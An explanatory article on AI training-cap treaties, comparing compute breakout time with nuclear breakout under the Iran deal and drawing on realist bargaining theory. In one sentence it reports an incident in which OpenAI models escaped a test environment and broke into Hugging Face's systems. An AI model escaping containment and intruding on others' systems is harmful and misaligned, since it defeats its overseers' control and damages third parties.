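# Chip stockpiles, fabrication capacity and breakout potential under AI training caps

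## What a training cap limits and what it leaves in place

A training cap is a treaty limit on the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The limit can apply to each training run or to all the training a state does over some period. In the second case, each state gets a quota, which is its share of the permitted total. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have drafted versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that AI systems will become dangerous faster than people learn to control them.

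A cap on training leaves in place the chips, the factories that make them, and the data centers that house and power them. A state can keep and expand all of these while obeying the cap, and so remain only weeks away from the training it has promised not to do. A rival under the same cap might be a year away. People who write about such treaties disagree over whether that difference matters more than the cap itself.

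### What training is and how engineers count it

The models behind today's chatbots each consist of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good parameter values. A computer runs a passage of text through the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For large models, the computer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

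Training a model consists of multiplications and additions, so engineers can measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it took. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, with two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

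FLOP is an amount, whereas chips have speeds. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as the yardstick for other AI chips, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. The size of a run is then:

FLOP in the run = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A training cap limits the total compute used in a training run, but none of the individual factors that determine it, such as the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, while one thousand take about a month. A treaty that forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to both fleets, but the owner of the larger one could exceed the cap ten times faster.

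### Why treaty drafts limit computation

Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, a London AI company, wrote an early draft treaty with full articles, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Under it, states would ban any AI system whose development took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, and would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. The ban would cover building, possessing and using such a system, and would apply to armies as well as companies.

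Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably measure that before the model exists. A developer does know beforehand roughly how much computation a run will take, so Miotti treated computation as a "proxy for the model's capabilities". Computation can also be physically inspected. Algorithms are easily copied and researchers carry ideas across borders, but a large run needs thousands of chips, a building and a power supply, which inspectors can visit and count. Under Miotti's draft, states would report the amounts and locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. Verifying compliance would then mean confirming that declared sites were not training above the limit and finding undeclared ones.

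Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as Miotti acknowledged. Better algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations, and so do smaller tricks such as new ways of prompting a finished model. The draft treaty therefore provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which are expected to fall. It also lets states add their own rules based on benchmark scores or parameter counts. Some of the drafting would need repair. Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or shorter formats, so the treaty, read literally, would not count most of the operations in a modern training run. And although the draft's definition of "compute" includes running a finished model, the thresholds count only the computation used to develop it.

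A falling threshold increases the ratio between the largest run a state could train and the largest it may train, even if everyone complies. If the permitted run halves in size each year while a state's chips double in number, that ratio grows fourfold every year.

### Four things a treaty could cap

Treaty writers have at least four quantities to choose from, and limits on them do quite different things.

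- They can cap the size of a training run, in FLOP. Inspectors then have to know what chips are doing, which is harder than knowing where they are. A state at the limit can still own as many chips as it likes.
- They can cap the stock of chips, installed or in storage, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match their computing power). This slows any forbidden run directly, since fewer chips take longer. States already above the limit would have to destroy, export or lock up the excess.
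- They can cap the production of chips, in units per month. The bottleneck may be the factories that etch the chips, the supply of fast memory, or the packaging plants that join the two. A production cap leaves existing chips alone, so a state with a large stock keeps its advantage until the chips wear out or become obsolete.
- They can cap data-center and power capacity, in megawatts. A million H100s need more than a gigawatt once servers and cooling are included, and chips without electricity train nothing. But a power limit by itself does not stop a state from filling warehouses with chips and building the power supply later.

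Miotti's operative limit is of the first kind only. The draft requires states to report hardware, and its preamble supports efforts to "safeguard the production and trade" of AI chips, but no article limits how many chips a state may own or make, or how much power it may connect to them. A state could sign, ratify, comply for five years and finish with ten times the chips it started with. (A later draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, extends the limits to chips and factories, while a proposal known as Plan A would let both sides build more under joint inspection.)

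States would also have a commercial reason to keep building data centers. Most people use AI through inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference uses much the same arithmetic as training and often the same chips, so a data center can in principle serve customers one month and train a model the next. Chips scattered over many small sites would be hard to convert, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results continuously over fast links, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups with little contact between them. Some companies also make chips only for inference. However, developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt tasks many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Much of that work is generating answers, and inference chips are already suited to it.

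Some current policy proposals would deliberately enlarge this stock of chips that could be converted to training. In a 2026 report on what it would mean to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors, the Washington think tank IFP proposed thresholds for the riskiest activities. Policy would encourage a company that crossed one to move computing power and staff into inference, new applications or safety research. IFP thinks careful pacing could forestall draconian measures such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers, which would also block beneficial uses. Its position is reasonable if the aim is to slow one dangerous kind of research and keep AI's economic benefits, but a later policy could move the computing power back into research, and the total keeps growing in the meantime.

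### Equal quotas, unequal distances

This unused potential, usually called latent compute, consists of the installed chips, chip output and data-center capacity that a state could use for forbidden training but does not use under the cap. The term echoes nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them quickly. The standard example is Japan, which has an advanced civilian nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons. Breakout means leaving a treaty, openly or in secret, to do what it forbids as fast as possible. Open breakout can be legal, since arms treaties commonly let members withdraw, and Miotti's draft also has a withdrawal clause.

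Two states that comply with the same training cap can differ widely in how quickly they could exceed it, because the cap doesn't limit how many chips they own. Suppose the cap forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors confirm that both states comply. State A owns the equivalent of one million H100s and State B the equivalent of 100,000. If both then decide to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and every chip joins the run and delivers 40% of its peak speed, A finishes in about 29 days and B in about 290.

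This is a very rough calculation. It ignores the time A would need to clear customers off its chips and rewire them. It also ignores the chips B's factories could add over nine months, which would narrow the gap and, for a large enough run, might reverse it. Still, it shows why a state could object to a cap that looks fair. International relations scholars distinguish absolute gains from relative gains, which are what a state gains compared with its rival. B might be safer with the cap than without it and still refuse to sign, because A would be much closer to breakout.

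How much weight B should give this depends on whether finishing a single large run months ahead of a rival would bring a lasting advantage, and whether B would notice in time to respond, by starting its own run or by some other means. The arithmetic cannot settle either question. If the advantage would not last, A's head start would matter little. Miotti's draft offers little help with the second question. Its emergency plans are for halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a run as it crosses the threshold, which assumes a government willing to stop it. For disputes between states, the draft prescribes consultation and peaceful settlement, and it leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations.

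### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Slowing AI by international agreement has become a much more mainstream idea this year, though mostly as something to prepare for. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

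The signers of the letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that each company "and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, so their reasoning applies to states as much as to firms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly described the industry's position as being that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no lab can risk slowing down alone. A verified treaty is meant to solve this problem, but it does so less well if one party can resume training much sooner than the other.

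Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but on narrower matters than a training cap. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments, with the next round due in November. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it AI. The incident channel resembles the hotline in Miotti's draft, but neither account mentions anything like the cap, which is the draft's central provision.

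*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a relative-gain objection from the side that believes it is ahead.

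Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip China can buy under license. Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so (AsiaOne, 2026). The United States already restricts Chinese chip stocks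 unilaterally, with no matching limit on its own. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails, none of which limits computation or chips: AI that does what people want and that people can stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends.

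IFP advises the US government to use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures, which are the part of this diplomacy closest to a training cap. It also advises the government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to ensure that America has the electricity and data centers to stay ahead. If the government took all of this advice, it would enter any later negotiation over a cap better able to verify one and with a larger lead in hardware, which a cap on training alone would not limit.

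## How breakout time is calculated for uranium and for chips

Analysts measure how close a country is to a bomb it has promised not to build by estimating its breakout time, the shortest time from the decision to break out to a stated result. For uranium, the result is usually enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. This estimate was central to the talks behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Much the same calculation works for AI chips, although the answer is harder to interpret.

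### The uranium calculation

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Power reactor fuel typically contains less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it through rows of centrifuges, which spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238.

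Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), worked through the numbers shortly before the deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. One bomb takes about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium by the IAEA's benchmark. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The sum is then:

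breakout time in years = SWU still needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

At 1 SWU each, 9,000 IR-1s need between six and seven months, and 18,000 need a little over three.

The 5,000 comes from a standard formula. If F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, then:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

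For 27 kg at 90%, made from natural uranium with 0.35% uranium-235 left in the waste, this gives about 4,900.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at low enrichment levels. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.5%, a plant has to remove 800 of the other atoms. Getting from there to 20% means removing another 165, and getting to 90% only about 27 more. Counting atoms is a crude measure of effort, but the real figures follow the same pattern. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts the work of reaching reactor grade at about two-thirds of the total needed for weapons grade. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), about 90% of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20%.

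A country with a stock of enriched uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. With 3.5% gas as feed, Heinonen's estimate falls to three months for 9,000 centrifuges and to between four and six weeks for 18,000. This requires a large enough stock. The Wisconsin Project estimated that one bomb takes about 685 kg of reactor-grade uranium, while the Washington Institute cites an official US figure of 1,750 kg at 3.9%. Part of such a difference can come from how much of the uranium-235 the plant extracts from its feed. A country in a hurry can extract less, which takes more material but less enrichment work.

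### How the JCPOA stretched breakout to a year

In early 2015 Iran had installed 18,458 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m model, and was running about 10,180 of the IR-1s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). It also had more than seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put breakout time at two to three months.

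That is longer than Heinonen's four to six weeks for a similar number of machines. These estimates vary because they depend on unknowns, such as how fast Iran could rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment and how many would break in the process. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States reportedly ran its own IR-1 centrifuges to check its assumptions.

American negotiators had instructions to push breakout time out to a year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could do this in several ways, since a larger uranium stock is tolerable with fewer centrifuges and the reverse. The deal's technical terms, in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, limited all the main inputs at once:

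- Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, for 10 years.
- It could enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, also for 15 years, and had to dilute the rest or sell it abroad.

At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges need almost a year to do 5,000 SWU of work. At 0.75 SWU they need nearly 16 months. The permitted 300 kg was too little for a bomb, but starting from it might have saved a month or two. The official figure of about a year falls well within that range. The purity limit mattered because a few hundred kilograms at 20% would have offset most of the effect of removing centrifuges.

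The annex let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges. Iran moved them, with much of their pipework, into a hall at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously and Iran could remove them only to replace broken ones. The annex also restricted building new centrifuges. Iran could resume building IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500. For 20 years, inspectors were to count the rotor tubes and bellows used in centrifuges and monitor the equipment that produces them. Without these provisions, the one-year figure would have been accurate only until Iran reinstalled its old centrifuges or built new ones.

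The annex restricted testing of advanced centrifuges to small numbers and named sites because they offered another way around the limits. Heinonen reported estimates that they might do ten to twenty times the work of an IR-1. The one-year breakout time was temporary, because the limits on capacity and stocks were due to start expiring in January 2026. Breakout time would then have begun to fall even if everyone had complied.

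### Bomb-building, secret plants and intentions

A breakout estimate covers only the time needed to produce the enriched gas. To make a weapon, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, build explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the weapon to a missile. When the JCPOA talks ended, US intelligence thought these steps would take about a year but could run alongside enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By that estimate, extending the enrichment time to a year made the two tasks about equally long. Once the enrichment time fell to weeks, the total time depended mainly on building the weapon, which is easier to hide than enrichment.

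The usual calculation also assumes that Iran would use the plants inspectors know about. The US government long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant, an approach analysts call a "sneak-out". Defense One points out that relying on secret sites alone would take much longer, because Iran would have to do without its declared stocks and machines. But it could combine the two, for example by making low-enriched uranium in the open and finishing the enrichment in a small hidden plant.

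The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* adds that a single bomb is an odd goal. A country that built only one would be relying entirely on an untested device, so it would more plausibly aim for several, which takes longer and gives others more chance to notice. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Iran's fell sharply after 2019 even though, as far as US intelligence could tell, its leaders had not decided to build a bomb.

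The officials who used the number knew most of this. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the Obama White House, wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to leave time for an international response. Heinonen divided it into detection time and action time. He thought the IAEA would notice an open breakout by Iran within about two weeks. If Iran hid the work, laboratory tests of samples could take three months or more, leaving other countries perhaps three or four months to act. A breakout estimate is therefore useful mainly alongside an estimate of how quickly others would detect the breakout.

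### After the American withdrawal

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Breakout time fell quickly. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put it at 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. A State Department official said in March 2022 that it was as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed it at "probably less than one week". By then Iran had better centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

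State Department officials also told the Congressional Research Service that full compliance with the old limits would no longer have restored the one-year breakout time. Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and it would keep that knowledge even if a treaty put the machines in storage.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three known to be operating, and began a second campaign in February 2026. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, May 2026) reports that before the first strikes, US agencies estimated Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After those strikes the estimate rose to nine months to a year, and the second campaign had not changed it. These figures include building the weapon, so they are not comparable with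 the one-year breakout time under the JCPOA, which covered only producing the material. The April truce did not last, and by September Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described a widening war.

Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time properly. The IAEA last estimated Iran's most worrying stock on June 13, 2025, at 440.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot establish the stock's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In a confidential report on November 13, the IAEA said it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned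 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The US director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Even if that is still true, outsiders can only guess at the size of the stock and the number of usable centrifuges, so they cannot calculate a reliable breakout time.

### The same calculation for chips

For a training run, the work is a number of operations and the machines are chips:

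breakout time = conversion delay + required FLOP / (chips used × speed per chip × utilization)

The conversion delay is the time needed to move customers off the chips, connect the chips for one large job, and prepare the data and software. Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves.

The inputs below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of any country's position. State A and State B from the earlier example have equal quotas, but A now has two million H100-equivalents and B has 200,000. The forbidden run is 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilization, each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

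A's chips together deliver 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and finish the run in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days. B's chips take about 145 days, more than four months longer.

If each state takes 30 days to convert its chips, the totals become 44 and 175 days. The ratio between them drops from ten to four, but A's lead in days stays the same. A would lose that lead only if its conversion took about 130 days longer than B's. That seems a lot, though A may well be slower, since a state with a large commercial fleet has more customers to disconnect and more scattered sites to link. A state may also be able to use far fewer chips than it owns. If only a quarter of A's chips are located where they can work on one run, the computation takes 58 days.

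### Adding production

A state that is breaking out can also keep installing new chips. At the speed assumed here, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 950,000 chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip working for one month. If a state starts with S chips and adds P chips a month at a steady rate, it finishes after T months, where:

S × T + ½ × P × T² = 950,000

If both states start with the same stock of 100,000 chips, each needs 9.5 months without new production. If A adds 500,000 chips a month, it finishes in about 1.8 months, and if B adds 50,000 a month, it finishes in about 4.5. A finishes well ahead despite equal quotas and stocks because its factories make more chips.

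Production has a weaker effect than stock, however. Ten times the stock makes a run ten times faster, but ten times the production makes it at most about three times faster (the square root of ten), because the new chips arrive gradually and the late ones contribute little. Production matters more for longer runs. In this example, B's new chips contribute more than its original 100,000 only if the run lasts over four months, while A's overtake the original stock in under two weeks.

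The formula generously assumes that each new chip joins the run on arrival. If a run has to finish with the chips it started with, a state does better to build up a larger fleet before starting. A would then do best to wait about 1.2 months and finish after 2.6 months, while B would do best to wait about 2.4 months and finish after 6.7 months.

There is also a long delay between starting a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory etches chips, and having a working chip in a data center. Etching an advanced wafer takes roughly three months. The chips must then be packaged with fast memory, tested, assembled into servers and installed, so six months is a reasonable estimate for the whole process. If the factories were already running at full rate before the breakout, the delay makes no difference at first, because the chips arriving in the first month were started half a year earlier. If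 the factories stood idle, no new chips arrive for six months. A then finishes in 7.0 months and B in 8.2, so most of A's advantage disappears.

| Chips at the start | Chips added per month | First new chips arrive | Time to finish 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | none | – | 14 days |
| 200,000 | none | – | 145 days |
| 100,000 | none | – | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | at once | 1.8 months |
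| 100,000 | 50,000 | at once | 4.5 months |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | after six months | 7.0 months |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | after six months | 8.2 months |

The table, which leaves out conversion delays, suggests that what factories are producing on the day of the breakout can matter more than what they could eventually produce. A cap that covers only training gives states no reason to slow the factories down. Finished chips in a warehouse avoid the wafer delay and need only servers, power and installation.

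### How far the comparison with uranium holds

In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute to uranium and call the analogy imperfect but encouraging. AI and nuclear technology both depend on an input that is hard to make and that inspectors could track. The paper compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant, because these are where computation and enrichment happen. FLOP then correspond to separative work, which is why the two formulas are so similar.

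On this reading, a partly trained model is the counterpart of a stock of enriched uranium. If the treaty permits runs up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a state can legally train a model to that limit and continue training it after breaking out. This saves at most a tenth of the training compute for a 10²⁷ FLOP model, whereas starting with reactor-grade uranium saves two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb. The number of chips therefore matters even more for AI than the number of centrifuges did for Iran. A tenth may be too low, though, because developers also use finished models to write code and prepare data for the next one, while enriched uranium does not make centrifuges faster.

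Chips can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb consumes its uranium, so a second bomb requires another 27 kg. A state that finishes one run can use the same chips, slightly more worn, to start another or to run the new model. The JCPOA could lengthen breakout by having Iran ship uranium abroad, but for AI training the only stock worth removing is the chips.

Iran gave up little by removing machines because, as Heinonen pointed out, its nuclear infrastructure was much larger than it needed. AI chips earn their owners money every day, and limiting them would shut down services unrelated to forbidden training. Forbidden use is also harder to distinguish from permitted use with chips than with uranium. Reactor fuel differs physically from bomb material, traces of which inspectors can find in dust, whereas identical chips can be used for inference or forbidden training. Sastry and colleagues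 note that chips are also harder to detect at borders because they aren't radioactive.

Scale also makes chips harder to count. The JCPOA dealt with fewer than 20,000 centrifuges, nearly all at two plants in one country. Millions of AI chips already exist, spread over many countries and owners. Inspectors would need a starting count before any breakout estimate was useful. Chip production, however, is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear export controls cover, while a single company handles some steps in making advanced chips. Inspectors might well find it easier to measure future production than the existing stock.

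A more serious difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. A state that steals a model's parameters can skip training and needs only the much smaller amount of compute it takes to run the model, so its breakout time is close to zero regardless of its stock of chips. Copying also threatens the state that breaks out first, which could use its whole fleet of chips for 14 days to train a model and then lose its lead to a single leak. Sastry and colleagues treat the ease of copying as a significant limit of the analogy and a reason for strong cybersecurity.

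Finishing a run also does not guarantee a strategic advantage. The model may be no better than a rival's, or its owner may need months of further testing and adaptation before it provides a decisive advantage. Iran's experience suggests that a short breakout time does not necessarily make a country stronger. Israel and the United States attacked Iran when it was less than a week from having enough material for a bomb, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that the program ended up undermining Iranian security. The delay after a training run could still be shorter than in the nuclear case, because the owner can start using the new model on the chips that trained it, with no equivalent of the year or so needed to build a bomb.

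The target is also much less certain for chips than for uranium. Physics sets roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and that amount does not fall each year. The 10²⁷ FLOP in the example is an arbitrary choice. Nobody knows how large a training run would give a state a decisive lead, and better algorithms keep lowering the requirement. If it halves, a state with a fixed stock of chips needs half the computing time. A recent proposal would base the terms of an AI pause on a target breakout time, as the JCPOA did for Iran's nuclear program. That would require choosing a FLOP figure first and then revising it repeatedly.

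## The case that faster breakout outweighs an equal quota

No court or police force stands above states, so if one state uses a breakout to coerce another, the victim can rely only on its own strength and its allies. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, starts from this condition. Waltz argues that when insecure states could all gain from a deal, they still ask which of them would gain most, because that state might use its advantage to damage or destroy the others. A state that reasons this way may refuse even a cap that would make it safer, if a rival would gain more from it.

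Joseph Grieco turned the idea into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values a deal at U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k, which is always above zero, measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a cap reduces the danger from AI by an amount worth 6 to State A and 6 to State B. If that were the only effect, both would sign. But if A's shorter breakout time is worth another 4 to A, B values the cap at 6 − 4k and refuses once k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing rivals, in security matters, and where a state can easily turn its gains into power, and all three conditions apply to Washington and Beijing on AI.

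The formula assumes, without explaining why, that B dislikes falling behind. A more convincing argument for refusing has to explain what A could later do with its advantage and why A cannot simply promise not to do it.

### Promises that a stronger state has no reason to keep

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how two states can fight even when each knows everything about the other and both would do better by settling. This happens when a large, rapid shift in power is coming and the state that will gain from it cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

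In a simple version of the model, two states divide a steady stream of benefits. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of it. Suppose it destroys a fifth, and the rising state has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 60% chance later. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 56% of the benefits (0.7 × 0.8). If it waits, the rising state can demand the 48% it could then expect to win by force (0.6 × 0.8), which leaves the declining state with 52%, so the declining state fights now.

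Both states would do better if the rising state could commit to taking only 40%. The declining state would then get 60% instead of the 56% it can expect from a fight now, and the rising state would get 40% instead of 24%. But once it is stronger, the rising state has no reason to settle for 40%, and nobody can force it to. Giving the declining state everything until then doesn't prevent a fight if the shift comes soon and both sides care enough about the future.

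For patient states, the condition for fighting is:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points. In Powell's more general version, agreement fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from settling.

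In Powell's argument, "fighting" covers any costly step that lets one side lock in a share of the benefits, including coups and preventive attacks as well as war. For AI, the step might be an all-out training program, an embargo on chips or the sabotage of a data center.

### What Beijing and Washington would each fear

Under an equal quota, China would give up large training runs while the United States kept a larger stock of chips. Beijing would put little trust in an American promise not to use those chips for forbidden training, because the United States left the Iran deal and tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit.

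Beijing could lose out even if neither state broke the treaty. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) points out that arms are useful partly because they influence how states settle other disputes. In an earlier model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, concessions make a rival stronger and so invite further demands. If power shifts smoothly, the states never fight. The stronger one makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other prefers to give way. Under a treaty with regular reviews, like Miotti's, a state that could leave and finish a large training run in two weeks might press for better terms at every review. The treaty would survive, but the slower state would keep making concessions.

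Under an equal cap, the United States would give up its current lead. While the cap held back American training, China could build chip factories and power plants, and perhaps hide a reserve of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that China could disguise large clusters of chips as part of an aluminum smelter or an industrial park near a big dam, where heavy power use is normal. It predicts that the United States would not learn of major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happened.

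The hidden reserve is the worry that best fits Powell's model, because a large reserve that appears all at once leaves no time to renegotiate. If Chinese capacity instead grows slowly and in plain view, the two sides can adjust the treaty's terms as they go, and no single year's change need be large enough to make breaking the treaty worthwhile.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that closer inspection often fails as a remedy, even though a state has less reason to start a forbidden run if its rival would notice at once. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state can always prove its compliance by opening its territory. But inspectors would also learn other things, such as where the state's forces are weak and how to attack them.

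To deter cheating, inspections need a high enough chance of catching violations. But inspections that raise this chance also reveal more about the inspected state, and beyond a certain point the inspecting state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires going beyond that point, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that the more quickly and reliably a state can arm, and the more it would gain by arming, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Under an equal training quota, the state with more chips could break out faster, so it would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

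Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, inspections could never reassure other countries that the programs had ended, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

AI data centers would probably also be hard to inspect safely. They hold trained models, unpublished methods and customers' data, and a plan of their power and cooling systems would help a saboteur. An inspector who copied a model's parameters could give the inspecting state in an afternoon what a breakout might take months to produce. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a secretive state that runs the relevant sites itself than for one with a free press and privately owned sites. China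 may therefore have more to lose from opening any one data center, although the United States would have to open more of them.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares 24 military technologies. States had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that were both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and widely used in the economy and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" of arms control and put AI in it. They judge how distinguishable a technology is partly by how quickly a state can convert it to military use, which is close to breakout time.

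Their pessimism is mainly about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code. A training cap would be somewhat easier to inspect because it forbids an oversized run whatever its purpose, though inspectors would still have to tell training from inference. In a later book, Vaynman argues that even states that expect deception sometimes risk an agreement with intensive verification when political change, such as a new leader, creates uncertainty.

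Another of Coe and Vaynman's results weakens the case for refusing a cap. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and decisively and the other could respond only slowly. The slow side would face the same danger without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of arming.

This weakens Beijing's objection more than Washington's. Without a cap, the United States would be training on its larger stock every day, so a cap can hardly make China's position worse unless China relies on it and slows its own buildup. But Washington would be giving up a lead it could otherwise use. The model also treats the speed at which a state can arm as fixed, whereas China could keep getting faster while a cap that covered only training was in force.

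### Critics of an AI treaty and advocates of an American lead

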